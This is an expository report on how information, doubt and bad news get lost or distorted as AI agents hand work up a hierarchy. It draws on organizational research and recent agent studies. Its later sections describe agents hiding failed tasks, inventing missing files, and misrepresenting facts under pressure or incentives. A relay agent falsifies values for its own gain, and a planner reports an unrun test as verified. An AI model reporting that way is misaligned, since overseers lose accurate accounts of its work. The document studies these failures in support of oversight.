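| GPT-6 Astra | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 1.31 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 2.59 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 2.03 |

Changing agents did not clearly harm any model's results, and Astra did slightly better when a fresh agent read the records. Letting the writer read all the records recovered 82 percent of the total loss for Astra, 70 percent for Sol, and only 40 percent for Terra, the weakest of the three, without making the notes longer. Terra probably gained less because it was worse at summarizing a long record.

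The 82 percent can mislead because a gain from changing agents offsets some of Astra's losses and makes the total smaller. Repeated compression accounts for 60 percent of the 1.80 marks lost to the two kinds of compression together.

These were also the worlds with the largest measured losses, and choosing them that way probably picked out some unlucky chains as well as hard rules. Writing from the records still helps on a broader set of worlds, though there is less loss to recover. On all 56 worlds, it raised Sol's score from 3.77 to 4.16. That gain of 0.39 marks (confidence interval 0.15 to 0.64) recovers 61 percent of the 0.64 marks lost. For Astra, it recovered 0.45 of the 0.54 marks lost on the 29 worlds where Liu tried it.

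Longer notes also helped. On Sol's ten worst worlds, raising the limit from 300 to 1,500 characters increased the Relay score from 1.65 to 3.83, slightly above the 3.47 reached with short notes based on the full records. Doubling the limit to 3,000 characters didn't improve the score further. Liu thinks a longer note partly substitutes for the full record because it has room for observations that the writer can't yet explain.

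Better instructions helped very little. Sol scored 1.98 when Liu asked it to revise the note it had inherited, and 1.57 when it had to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. Asking for particular kinds of facts helped a great deal in CtxGap, but there the writer could search the whole record, and an instruction can't make a writer include evidence it never saw.

### Why the notes stopped improving

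Liu also used a model to check each note against the list of rules. On average, Sol's notes stated 30 percent of a world's rules correctly after the first life and 50 percent after the fifth, then stopped improving. Astra's notes went from 24 to 50 percent.

Two rates explain most of this plateau. When a note stated a rule correctly, the next note did so too about 88 percent of the time. When a note left a rule out, the next one supplied it only about 15 percent of the time. If p is the share of rules in the current note, the expected share in the next one is

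p_next = 0.88p + 0.15(1 − p)

The share stops changing when as many rules drop out as come in, at p = 0.15 / (0.12 + 0.15), or about 56 percent. Starting from Sol's 30 percent, the formula predicts 48 percent after the fifth life and 53 percent after the eighth. Both are close to the measured 50 percent, although the formula treats all rules as equally hard to find. In worlds like the one with the dials and lamps, Sol's late notes stated only 17 percent of the rules.

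False rules were less of a problem in these chains than missing ones, making up only 4 to 6 percent of the rules in late notes. But when a note contained a false rule, the next note repeated it about half the time and corrected it in only 16 to 20 percent of cases.

A coordinator that only reads and writes reports is in a worse position than these agents, because it doesn't play and so can't supply missing facts. The 15 percent becomes zero, and the formula shrinks to Williamson's:

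p_next = 0.88p

The share of facts that survives then keeps falling toward zero as handoffs are added. After two such handoffs, 77 percent of the facts remain, and after four, 60 percent. In the payments review, the coordinator and the lead agent each add one of these handoffs, and their losses come on top of any facts missing from the worker's report.

The real rate could be higher or lower than 88 percent. Liu's agents could see a rule at work again in their own life, which may have reminded them to keep it. Each also had only one note to pass on, while a coordinator has to fit five reports into one. But a good coordinator will try to keep the findings that matter most, whereas the 88 percent is an average over all the rules.

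The number of layers can also understate how often agents have rewritten the information. Many agents condense their own history whenever their context window fills up, and some build each new summary on the last one. A worker that does this three times before writing its report has already summarized its early findings three times, but a diagram of the hierarchy would not show those summaries.

### What carries over to real work

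Liu's worlds are small and artificial, which let Liu check every note against a complete list of rules. Nobody has such a list for a real software project. Liu claims only that the experiment can separate the causes of the losses, not that the losses would be the same size elsewhere. The models came from two providers, and Liu ran the full set of comparisons on only ten worlds for each of three models. The program and the data behind the worlds are not public, so others can't easily repeat the test.

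The worlds also reward agents for discovering rules over several lives, and a chain of notes should do worst at that. In many real handoffs, the writer passes on facts it already understands, such as which files it changed. Liu's results for the easiest worlds suggest that agents can hand over such facts with hardly any loss. An unexplained refund failure is more like one of the harder worlds, because its meaning may become clear only when someone compares it with other tests.

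*Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) studied a single handoff on real coding tasks. The researchers interrupted an agent and gave its successor the code alone, the raw record, a free-form summary or structured notes. According to Liu, this material saved the successors work but had a smaller effect on how many tasks they solved.

No form of handoff was best every time. In one task, only the agent with the raw record succeeded. In another, only the agent with the structured notes did. Those notes identified the bug, the relevant test and what was uncertain about the first agent's partial fix. In a third, the agents with the raw record and the free-form summary both succeeded, while the structured notes left it unclear whether the first agent had tested its change. Short notes sometimes kept the general account but left out the exact test command or a warning that the next agent needed.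 The instructions therefore told agents to treat a handoff as evidence to check.

Liu recommends storing the raw record and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. That was easy in these worlds, where one agent could keep all eight lives in a single conversation. In the payments review, a coordinator would have to read 300,000 tokens of records from its five workers, and the lead agent would have to read all 1.5 million. Builders add layers so that no agent has to read that much. A model that reads poorly at such lengths could also lose more than it gains, as Terra's smaller recovery suggests.

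The company could instead let the lead agent skip one round of summarizing and read the workers' reports directly. The 25 reports total 37,500 tokens, compared with 5,000 for the coordinators' reports. The lead agent could then compare faults that different coordinators had each dismissed, but only if the workers had reported them. To find faults the workers left out, someone would still have to open the records, but searching one worker's 60,000 tokens for failed refunds takes far less work than reading everything.

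## How doubt disappears on the way up

A finding can reach the overseer intact and still mislead them if the doubt about it is lost along the way. In their 1958 book *Organizations*, James March and Herbert Simon called this uncertainty absorption, which happens when someone draws an inference from a body of evidence and passes on the inference without the evidence.

The recipient of such a message can check whether it is consistent with itself and with other messages, but otherwise has to trust whoever drew the inference. March and Simon argued that this gives influence to the people closest to the evidence, because their conclusions become the facts that everyone else works from. In a hierarchy of agents, the workers are closest to the evidence. If a worker writes "the failures come from a rounding error", it has settled the cause without its coordinator knowing that the cause was in question.

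### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

In October 2002, the US intelligence agencies completed a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programs. Days later, the government published an unclassified paper on the same subject. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence compared the two in its 2004 report on prewar intelligence and found that the public paper had dropped many of the caveats. It omitted phrases such as "we judge" and "we assess", which made opinions read as facts.

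On chemical weapons, the classified estimate said that the agencies had little specific information about Iraq's stockpile, but that Iraq probably had at least 100 metric tons and possibly as much as 500. The public paper said that Iraq probably had a few hundred tons. It kept the word "probably" but left out the caveat about limited information. This was a more important loss than a missing phrase, because readers couldn't tell how little evidence there was.

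The agencies had also disagreed with one another. The public paper said that some specialists thought Iraq's aluminum tubes were meant for conventional weapons, but it didn't name their agencies. One was the Department of Energy, which had the government's experts on uranium centrifuges. The paper left out the Air Force's dissent about the purpose of Iraq's drones. The committee concluded that removing the caveats misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public.

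Much of the doubt had disappeared before anyone wrote the public paper. The committee found that most of the major judgments in the classified estimate were overstated or unsupported by the underlying intelligence. It partly blamed "layering", in which analysts built new assessments on earlier ones without carrying the earlier uncertainties forward.

### Three inferences in one sentence

Layering does a lot of damage even when each step is fairly safe. Suppose the worker that tests refunds draws three inferences: the change of currency caused the failures, the fault lies in the supplier's conversion software, and the supplier's latest update fixes it. If each is 80 percent likely and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is

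0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

or about 51 percent. The worker then reports that the supplier's update fixes the refund failures. That is one flat statement, barely more likely to be true than a coin toss, and nothing in it shows that it rests on three inferences. To be 80 percent sure of the whole chain, the worker would need to be about 93 percent sure of each step.

The coordinator starts from that statement. If it adds an inference that is 80 percent likely, and the lead agent adds another, the chance that all five are true falls to 33 percent. No agent has been reckless, and each might honestly describe its own step as probable.

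### What models do to cautious wording

Language models tend to broaden claims when they summarize. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. A summary overgeneralized if, for example, it turned a result about the patients in one trial into a statement about patients in general, or turned a finding into a recommendation. Even when instructed to be accurate, DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26 to 73 percent of cases. The odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people.

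Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones. All of these models are now more than a year old, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones. A broader claim such as "Refunds fail after a change of currency" may turn out to be true, but readers can't tell from it that the worker observed only two such failures.

*Lost Before Translation* tracked hedges, the words that mark a statement as uncertain, conditional or second-hand, through chains of AI retellings. The hedges had a half-life of one step, so about half were gone after a single retelling. The researchers infer that certainty grows, because the hedged claims often outlasted their hedges. But the source article contained only two hedges, one of them a councilman's view that a budget was "likely to increase". A hedge can also disappear along with its claim, which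 loses information but doesn't make readers overconfident.

In a second experiment, the researchers wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners and weight. All gave the same facts, but the wording ranged from "speculative" to "mathematical fact". Gemini 3.0 Flash retold each version in 100 separate chains of 100 retellings, and the researchers scored how assertive the results were from 0 to 10.

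The texts' confidence scores started between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4. The most cautious texts gained an average of 1.7 points, while the boldest lost 2.3. Because retelling can lower confidence as well as raise it, a text's tone becomes nearly useless as a guide to the evidence. A guess and an established result end up sounding much the same, so an overseer would trust the guess too much and the established result too little. The researchers scored the texts only every ten steps, so the experiment can't show how much of this happens in the first three handoffs.

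Disagreement faded similarly. Another text described three views on how organizations should handle personal data, each with trade-offs. After 100 retellings, the texts contained an average of 0.9 of the three views, and only 59 percent still mentioned any trade-off. Models often replaced "some people think" with a neutral framework for understanding the issue. People who read texts from the ends of such chains found them more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts.

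### Hedged remarks stored as facts

An agent's memory is also a handoff between sessions. Memory products such as mem0 and LangMem use a language model to extract facts from conversations and store them. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested both products with a user's passing remark that someone called Alice had been promoted to admin. Both stored the promotion as an established fact for all five wordings of the remark. Results were much the same with four different extraction models in mem0.

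A second agent then used the stored fact to decide whether to grant Alice's requests for access. Her real clearance was only "viewer", so it should have refused most of them. To find out which part of the wording mattered, Kwon also gave the false claim directly to five models in several forms:

| How the claim was worded | Requests wrongly granted |
|---|---|
| Flat statement | 81% on every model |
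| Flat statement credited to a "system of record" | 81% on every model |
| "A user states" that she is an admin | 47% on one model, 79–81% on the others |
| "Reportedly" an admin | 68% on one model, 81% on the others |
| "Probably" an admin | 0–40% |
| Recorded but never verified | 0–1% |

The models' decisions depended mostly on how confident the claim sounded and little on where it came from. They treated "reportedly" almost like no hedge, though their written explanations suggest different reasons. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B never discussed the word in the 19 cases Kwon checked for each, and went on as if Alice were an admin. In 18 of 19 cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 pointed out that nobody had verified the claim, then granted the request anyway. GPT-5.4, a stronger model, granted only 5 percent of requests when the claim was hearsay, so the problem may shrink as models improve.

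The agent can also wrongly grant requests when nobody has planted a false claim. In another test, Alice had been an admin but later lost that status. If the same conversation mentioned the change, both products updated the record and the agent wrongly granted no requests. If the change happened elsewhere, the old remark stayed in memory as a current fact, and the agent wrongly granted 69 percent of requests with mem0 and 75 percent with LangMem. Kwon built all these scenarios by hand, so they show how the failure works but not how often it happens in real use.

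### Confidence laundering

Doubt can also disappear without any rewriting, because many handoffs give the agent no way to express it. An agent that sends a search query, fills in a form or chooses "pass" or "fail" must commit to one option. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the result "confidence laundering": an uncertain decision takes a clean, valid form, and the next agent trusts it more than it should.

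Suppose an agent is choosing among three search queries, and gives them probabilities of 95, 3 and 2 percent in one case and 36, 34 and 30 percent in another. It sends the same query both times, although its uncertainty is about 0.3 bits in the first case and 1.6 bits in the second. The next agent can estimate for itself how reliable the query is, but if it has only the query, its estimate must be the same in both cases.

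Shi and colleagues tested how much of a model's doubt a recipient could recover. A small model, Qwen-1.5B, searched the web and answered questions that require several facts. The researchers sampled 20 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. If the answers fell into many groups, the model counted as uncertain. A separate predictor then had to pick out the uncertain cases from what the model passed on:

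| What the predictor received | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 0.618 |
| The answer and a confidence score | 0.667 |
| The answer and a written description of the doubt | 0.785 |
| The answer and data from the model's internal states | 0.874 |

AUROC is the chance that the predictor ranks a random uncertain case above a random certain one, so guessing would score 0.5. The answer alone revealed very little about the model's uncertainty, and the difficulty of the question didn't help much either. By a strict measure, the model was highly uncertain about 78 percent of the easy questions and 77 percent of the hard ones, so a coordinator can't safely assume that a worker is sure of its answer just because the task looks simple.

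The test used one small model. It shows that more of the doubt was recoverable, but not that a coordinator would make better decisions with it.

### How source labels drift

Some labels show whether a statement was reported by someone, inferred or assumed by an agent, generated by a model, or verified by a document. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, include the loss of such labels in a taxonomy of what goes wrong between agents in company workflows. In their example, someone records "the customer claims the integration is certified" as "the integration is certified". The new version is shorter and reads better, and a later agent has no reason to question it.

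The taxonomy separates this from two related kinds of drift. A commitment drifts when "probably acceptable if X and Y" becomes "Legal is comfortable" and then "Legal approved". A shared record drifts when agents work from different versions of it. For example, a support agent might issue a refund against a balance that finance has already changed.

The EAIR experiments set out to test only the drift of commitments. In each run, a finance manager said in a meeting that they personally leaned toward giving a customer an 18 percent discount. The pricing committee, which had to approve it, hadn't received a request. Only the first agent saw the transcript of the meeting. Others then worked from its summary to fill in the customer database, prepare a forecast and write to the customer. The whole process could run twice. Across 150 runs with ten models, a judging model checked each document for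 errors:

| Document | Misstated how firm the information was | Misstated whether anyone had decided |
|---|---|---|
| First summary | 93.8% | 2.1% |
| Customer database | 54.9% | 28.7% |
| Forecast | 54.5% | 25.3% |
| Email as sent | 36.0% | 25.0% |
| Second summary | 60.9% | 39.6% |

The first summary almost always dropped the hedge, but it hardly ever claimed that someone had approved the discount. That error mostly began later. The database limited notes to 200 characters and offered four status values for a request, none of which meant that one manager liked the idea but nobody with authority had seen it. An agent that no longer had the hedge had to choose the nearest value, and the next agent read that value as a decision.

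In 25.3 percent of runs, the customer received an email that misstated whether the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval. In 60 of the 96 runs where wrong information appeared during a handoff, the agents caught it before it reached the customer.

One of Kwon's tests measures how often labels such as "reported" disappear, which Ma and colleagues don't measure. Zep, a memory product designed to reconcile new information with old, stored a remark as plain fact in none of 12 cases when the remark said "probably", in 11 of 12 when it was a rumor, and in all 12 when it named someone as its source. Zep therefore lost the words that describe a source most often, and models in Kwon's other tests also ignored those words most often.

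A label can also change into a stronger one. Ma and colleagues examined logs from other researchers' multi-agent systems and found an agent that couldn't run a test because a software library was missing. The agent reported this but included the output it expected. The planner mistook the prediction for a real result and declared the fix verified. In the payments review, the same mistake could lead to a report that a refund test passed when it never ran.

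### Tags, warnings and a second source

The simplest remedy is to attach a warning to the doubtful statement. Kwon tried a passive tag, which said that nobody had verified the information, and an instruction not to trust it and to refer any decision that depended on it to someone else. Kwon also ran both with correct information, to see what the caution cost:

| What came with Alice's clearance | Wrong grants when it was false | Needless referrals when it was true |
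|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77% | 0% |
| An "unverified" tag | 18–77% | 0–74% |
| An instruction not to trust it | 0% | 100% |

The tag had no effect on GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 72B. It reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong grants to 18 percent, but Sonnet then referred 42 percent of the decisions it could have made correctly. With the instruction, every model avoided mistakes only by referring every decision.

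A second source worked far better. When three of the models could also look up Alice's clearance in a staff directory, they made no wrong grants and no needless referrals. Kwon had made sure the directory was right, but a real one might be out of date, or someone might have filled it in from the same remark. The lookup also requires a tool call, and someone has to maintain the directory.

### Keeping the original hedge

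Another approach, which Kwon tested, is to tell the model that extracts facts to preserve how sure the speaker was. Wrong grants based on hearsay fell from 45 to 10 percent, while referrals rose from 35 to 70 percent. Confident statements from reliable sources stayed confident, and the agent acted on them correctly. The model still recorded some hedged remarks as facts. The instruction adds only a few words to the prompt and the memory, but someone has to spend time handling the referrals.

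Keeping the speaker's exact words isn't always enough. When the memory stored the remark verbatim as something "a user noted", Sonnet made no wrong grants, but the other four models made as many as they had with the flat version. Kwon therefore recommends wording the claim itself tentatively. "Alice may be an admin" works better than "Alice is an admin (unverified)" because a reader who ignores the tag still reads a confident claim. The next summarizer can probably also drop the tag more easily than the word "may".

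This protects only against honest mistakes. Anyone who can write to the memory can state a lie confidently. In Kwon's tests, the models accepted forged claims of authority, such as confirmation by the personnel department, as readily as plain statements.

Ma and colleagues tried changing the workflow instead. One agent diagnosed the failures, another changed how information passed between the roles, and a third reviewed the changes. The customer still received a false status in three of 20 new runs of the repaired discount workflow. There were no such failures in 80 runs with the repairs for the four other risks they studied. Twenty runs are too few to tell how much the discount repair helped, but commitments were the hardest of the five to protect.

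### Why one number cannot say what is in doubt

A confidence score is short, and an agent can attach one to every statement. It works well in cases like the machine with three sensors, where the only question is whether the machine is faulty and everyone knows how to combine the evidence. But if the refund worker reports 70 percent confidence that refunds work, it might have tested too few currencies, the test system might be unreliable, or the worker might not understand the two failures. The coordinator should order more tests in the first case, repair the test system in the second, and ask another worker in the third, but the score is the same in all three. A single percentage can also hide a pattern, as the 5 percent failure rate did with refunds after a currency change.

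A coordinator also can't always combine several confidence scores. When three inferences are each 80 percent likely, the chance that all three are true is 51 percent if they are independent, 80 percent if they depend on one assumption and are all true or all false with it, and 40 percent if no two can be wrong at once. The coordinator can't tell which case applies from the scores alone. It would need to know what each inference rests on.

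Finally, a recipient who gets only one answer and its score doesn't know how likely the other answers are if new evidence contradicts it. In an example from *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model answering a statistics question gave option D a 92 percent probability and option B, the correct answer, only 5 percent. The system raised B to 77 percent after it was given a worked solution, and to 87 percent after a check of that solution. The researchers picked this case because it went well, but it shows why the alternatives are worth passing on.

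### Carriers built from internal states

LProp passes doubt between agents without putting it into words. A language model represents the text it is reading as long lists of numbers, called its internal states. For each possible answer, LProp stores a probability and 64 numbers condensed from these states, together called a carrier. As the receiving model reads new evidence, a small trained network uses the carrier to adjust the probabilities.

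To create handoffs, the researchers split the evidence for each question. With one set of yes-or-no questions, for example, the first part of a passage went only to the sending model, and the rest reached the receiver in two steps. They compared several kinds of handoff on Qwen3-8B. Pooling their four sets of questions, 2,306 in all, gives these results:

| What the receiver got from the sender | Correct final answers |
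|---|---|
| First answers, before any revision | 67.1% |
| A probability for each answer | 70.5% |
| A text summary of up to 128 tokens | 74.4% |
| The full LProp carrier | 75.9% |

The carrier did best on all four sets, but the short summary achieved 83 percent of the carrier's improvement, and probabilities alone achieved 38 percent. Most of the benefit therefore came from telling the receiver what the evidence was, which ordinary text can do.

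On average, LProp used 61 percent fewer tokens than a method that stores confidence and explanations as text and has the agent reconsider them. That comparison doesn't count training, and it leaves out the short summary, the closest competing method. LProp also can't recover an answer that the sender never listed as a possibility.

The practical limits are more serious for a hierarchy. The software needs access to the model's internal states, which companies that sell models over the internet generally don't provide. The researchers must also fit the system to each model, so a worker built on one model can't simply send its carrier to a coordinator built on another. And a person can't read 64 numbers about each possible answer, so whatever the agents in the payments review send one another, they still have to write on the last page that both refunds after a currency change failed and that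 nobody knows why.

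## Reports shaded to please the superior

Shading depends on what the superior seems to want to hear, unlike the loss of doubt that often happens without any agent intending it. Suppose the lead agent in the payments review tells its coordinators that the company hopes to release on Friday. A coordinator that would have opened its report with the refund failures might now call them "minor issues under investigation", although the workers' reports haven't changed.

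Management textbooks call this filtering. Organizational Behavior's *Barriers to Effective Communication* defines it as deliberately manipulating information so the receiver sees it more favorably, and says each extra level in a hierarchy creates more opportunities for it. Much of the classic evidence on when people filter comes from the 1960s and 1970s.

### Ambition and withheld problems

In a 1962 study, William Read asked both members of 52 manager-superior pairs from large companies how difficult various problems were for the manager. The more a manager wanted promotion, the less the two answers agreed, though the link was weaker when the manager trusted the superior. One would expect this pattern if ambitious managers hid their problems, but the study doesn't prove that they did, because poor agreement could also mean that the superior wasn't listening.

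Charles O'Reilly tested the role of trust more directly in 1978, in the laboratory and in real organizations. People who distrusted the receiver of a message held back more information, especially facts that reflected badly on themselves. Athanassiades had already described upward distortion as a way for subordinates to get what they need.

Gordon Tullock's *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965) and Downs's *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967) built theories of government on the same idea. Officials depend on their superiors for promotion and salary, so they tend to pass on what serves their own interests. Wikisum's *Downs*, a set of student notes on Downs's book, lists two purely self-interested types: climbers, who want power, income and prestige, and conservers, who want security and convenience. Climbers have a reason to exaggerate successes, and conservers to keep quiet about anything that might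 cause trouble.

Self-interest can extend beyond a person's career. Brandts and Cooper (2025) give the example of product designers who always want more staff for their own group, even if the company needs those people more in marketing. The people who are closest to the work and know the most about it may also care most about what the manager decides.

Shading compounds differently from the losses in Williamson's model, where every level loses the same fraction of everything. Suppose each of three handoffs passes on 90 percent of good findings but only 60 percent of bad ones. Then about 73 percent of the good findings and 22 percent of the bad ones reach the top. If the workers found equal numbers of each, the overseer reads more than three good findings for every bad one.

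### Reluctance to pass on bad news

People also hold back bad news when they have nothing to gain. *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes a 1970 experiment by Rosen and Tesser in which 36 participants each learned that somebody else was to call home about some good or bad news. An accomplice of the researchers then came in, posing as that person. All but one of the participants mentioned the message. When the news was good, 82 percent also said so, but only 26 percent did when it was bad, even after the accomplice asked whether they knew anything else about the call. Many of the agents in CtxGap similarly mentioned a fact without conveying it.

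A 1972 follow-up varied who came into the room. When the news concerned that person, all the participants passed on good news, but only half passed on bad news. When the news concerned somebody else, 85 percent explained the message, whether it was good or bad. An auditor with no stake in a project may therefore hear more about its problems than the manager responsible for it.

Fear of blame can't fully explain the reluctance to pass on bad news. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979) describes an experiment with postcards left on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. When the message was important, people who found the cards returned more of those with good news than bad news, except in Madrid. They had never met the recipient, who would have had little reason to blame them.

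A clear duty to report may make people less reluctant to deliver bad news. Head and colleagues told 35 students playing middle managers to pass on decisions about budgets. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the students chose face-to-face meetings for bad news more often than memos or phone calls. The researchers suggest that the role and the explicit instruction explain why their result differed from those of earlier experiments. But the students were passing decisions down to subordinates, so they had less to fear than someone reporting a failure to a superior.

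### How much a biased sender can convey

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much an informed person can credibly tell a decision maker who wants something slightly different. Their model covers "cheap talk", messages that take no effort or money to send and that the receiver can't check.

Suppose a worker knows how ready the payments system is, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The supervisor decides what share of customers should get the system first. If readiness is θ, the supervisor's ideal share is θ and the worker's is θ + b, where b is the worker's bias. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual share and its own ideal. With a bias of 1/20, the worker's ideal share is 5 percentage points higher than the supervisor's.

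Even this small difference makes exact reports useless. If the supervisor believed every number, the worker would gain by always adding 0.05. The supervisor would learn to subtract 0.05, and the worker would then gain by adding more, so no exact scale is stable. A few broad categories can be stable, because a worker who exaggerates has to move up a whole category, which may overshoot even the worker's own ideal.

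For each category, the supervisor's best choice is its midpoint. At a boundary between two categories, the worker must be indifferent between them, so the worker's ideal must lie halfway between their midpoints. If the boundaries are a₀ = 0, a₁, a₂ and so on up to 1, this means

aᵢ + b = ½ · [(aᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ)/2 + (aᵢ + aᵢ₊₁)/2]

which rearranges to

(aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ) = (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁) + 4b

Each category is therefore wider than the one below it by 4b, which is 0.2 here. If the lowest of three categories has width w, the widths add up to 3w + 0.6. They must total 1, so w is about 0.13. Four categories would need 4w + 1.2, which is already more than 1, so three is the most this worker can use:

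| Report | Readiness it covers | Share the supervisor chooses |
|---|---|---|
| "Poor" | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| "Fair" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| "Good" | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

In general, N categories are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. A bias of 1/100 allows seven categories. With a bias of 1/4 or more, only one category is possible, so the report carries no information. In the example above, the report carries about 1.4 bits, while an honest figure to the nearest hundredth would carry about 6.6.

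Good news is the least precise, because the supervisor has more reason to believe bad news, which goes against the worker's interest. "Good" covers more than half the scale, so it can describe a system that barely works or one that works perfectly.

In this model, a supervisor who knows the worker's bias correctly reads "good" as 0.73 on average, so the harm is a loss of detail. Averaged over all cases, both the supervisor and the worker would do better if the worker could commit to exact, honest reports.

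Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022) point out in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking* that people usually share more information than the theory predicts. In their experiment, however, most truthful messages were also the sender's best move, given what the sender expected the receiver to do. People who are honest for that reason could stop being honest if their expectations changed.

### What a coordinator changes

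The worker's report may also pass through a coordinator with its own bias, say 0.10, which is twice the worker's. The coordinator receives only "poor", "fair" or "good". If it receives "poor", it expects a readiness of 0.07 and would like a share of 0.17. That is closer to the 0.07 that "poor" would bring than to the 0.30 that "fair" would, so it passes "poor" on unchanged. The coordinator does no further damage, because the categories are already too coarse for a small exaggeration.

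A coordinator with a bias of 0.15 aims for 0.22, which is closer to 0.30, so it changes "poor" to "fair". Once the supervisor expects that, the three categories no longer work. The coordinator's reports can then distinguish at most two categories, divided at 0.4.

Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada studied chains of biased intermediaries in *Hierarchical Cheap Talk* (2013). If everyone follows a fixed rule, adding an intermediary can't increase the information that reaches the top. An extra intermediary can occasionally help when intermediaries sometimes choose their messages at random, because the noise makes exaggeration less rewarding for the original sender, though few builders would want to rely on this.

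The model's weak point for AI agents is its assumption that the supervisor knows the bias. People have some idea of what a head of sales wants. A lead agent may have no idea which way a coordinator is biased, or whether it is biased at all, and so can't translate "good" into 0.73. If it takes the report at face value, its estimate will be wrong as well as imprecise.

### Agents that hide a failed task

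Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested whether agents admit to the person they work for that they couldn't do a task. They define "agentic upward deception" as

Φ(report, goal) > Φ(record, goal)

where Φ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The inequality holds only when the report implies success and the record shows failure.

The researchers wrote 200 tasks, in fields such as medicine, law and economics, and sabotaged each one. They gave the tasks to 11 models and had GPT-5 judge the final answers. No instruction encouraged the agents to lie.

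| What went wrong | Failures hidden, average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| The tools for reading the file were broken | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file didn't contain the answer | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one was next to it | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
| The agent had no tool to download the file | 72.0% | 30–97.5% |
| The file to download didn't exist | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

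In the third row, the agent hid the failure by answering from the wrong file without saying so. In the last two, agents sometimes invented the missing file, saved it under the requested name and worked from it. In about 22 percent of cases where the tool was missing and 45 percent where the file didn't exist, they did this without any sign that the file was invented. In another example, an agent's log included the line "Dose found: None", but its answer gave a specific dose of a blood thinner.

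GPT-5 hid none of the failures in the last row, because it consistently labelled its substitute files as synthetic. Guo and colleagues found that OpenAI had trained it specifically against deception, according to its system card, the safety document OpenAI published with the model. The training did not carry over to every situation, since GPT-5 still hid 62.5 percent of failures when the reading tools were broken.

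Telling the agent to report problems and not to guess helped, but not enough. It reduced hidden failures from 64 to 25 percent, from 83 to 50 percent and from 78 to 30 percent on the three models tested. Dropping the requirement to answer in a set format, such as multiple choice, reduced them by 23 to 40 percentage points. A format with no place for "I couldn't open the file" evidently works like the customer database with no status for an undecided discount. Removing the follow-up task, so that the agent only had to download a file, reduced hidden failures by 3 to 20 points.

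These experiments show that reports leave out failures, but not that agents omit them to please anyone. An agent that wrote a complete-looking answer regardless of what its superior wanted would get the same scores. To test for shading, researchers have to keep the facts the same and change the incentives.

### Changing the incentives and keeping the facts

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DECEPEVAL*, do this with 1,532 pairs of tasks. (They are not the team behind CtxGap.) Both versions of a task have the same facts, files and tools. The neutral version has ordinary instructions, and the other adds one of four conditions:

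- pressure, such as a warning that the agent may be replaced if it misses a deadline
- an incentive, such as a better ranking
- an opportunity, such as a system that trusts the agent's own account of its review
- a conflict, such as a department that wants its original conclusion preserved although the evidence has changed

Nine models took part, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Claude Fable 5 judged whether each agent had misrepresented facts it had been given. The averages across the nine models are:

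| Kind of task | Neutral version | With an added condition | Range with the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting the results | 9.8% | 51.3% | 27–81% |
| Writing and testing code | 9.7% | 37.3% | 11–68% |
| Long tasks with changing facts | 31.3% | 87.0% | 48–99.6% |

Every model misrepresented more in every kind of task when the researchers added a condition. A good score under neutral instructions was little protection. Grok 4.5's misrepresentation rate rose from 3.1 to 99.6 percent on the long tasks. A builder who tests a coordinator only with neutral requests could therefore badly misjudge how it will report to a lead agent whose requests favor good news.

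In the tasks with tools, incentives had the largest effect on eight of the nine models, and pressure had the smallest on seven. Combining all four conditions on Claude Opus 5 reduced misrepresentation from 58.7 percent with an incentive alone to 19.3 percent, and raised outright refusals from 24.2 to 57 percent. Many of the model's responses included safety warnings, so the combined version may have looked too much like a request to cheat. A casual remark about Friday's release could therefore do more harm than an open demand for a favorable report.

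Misrepresentation was also least common in software engineering, where results are easy to check. With an added condition, the rate there was 37 percent, compared with 73 to 74 percent in medicine, law and finance. Xu and colleagues suggest that tests anyone can run explain part of the gap. The fields differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of checking.

The high rates are partly due to the task design. An agent that preserves a conclusion because a department told it to is following an order as well as misleading its readers, and a real superior may never give an order that conflicts with honest reporting. The judge agreed with groups of human reviewers on 97 of 100 cases. Most of the disagreements involved subtle concealment, which is the hardest kind for an overseer to notice.

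### A relay agent with its own score

In those tests, the agent dealt directly with the person or system that gave it the task. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, tested an agent that relayed information from a coordinator to a second agent. The coordinator sent the first agent a list of map squares to explore, with their true values. The first agent had to forward the squares and values to the second, which couldn't see the map. The two agents then explored one square each. Both had instructions to maximize the team's score first and their own second.

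Of the 128 values the relay agent forwarded, 72 (56 percent) were false. The rate was between 37.5 and 75 percent in each of the eight runs. Most of the lies were small. In one round, the relay agent reported a square worth 2 as 0 and a square worth 1 as 2. The second agent chose the square with the inflated value, and the relay agent took the better one for itself.

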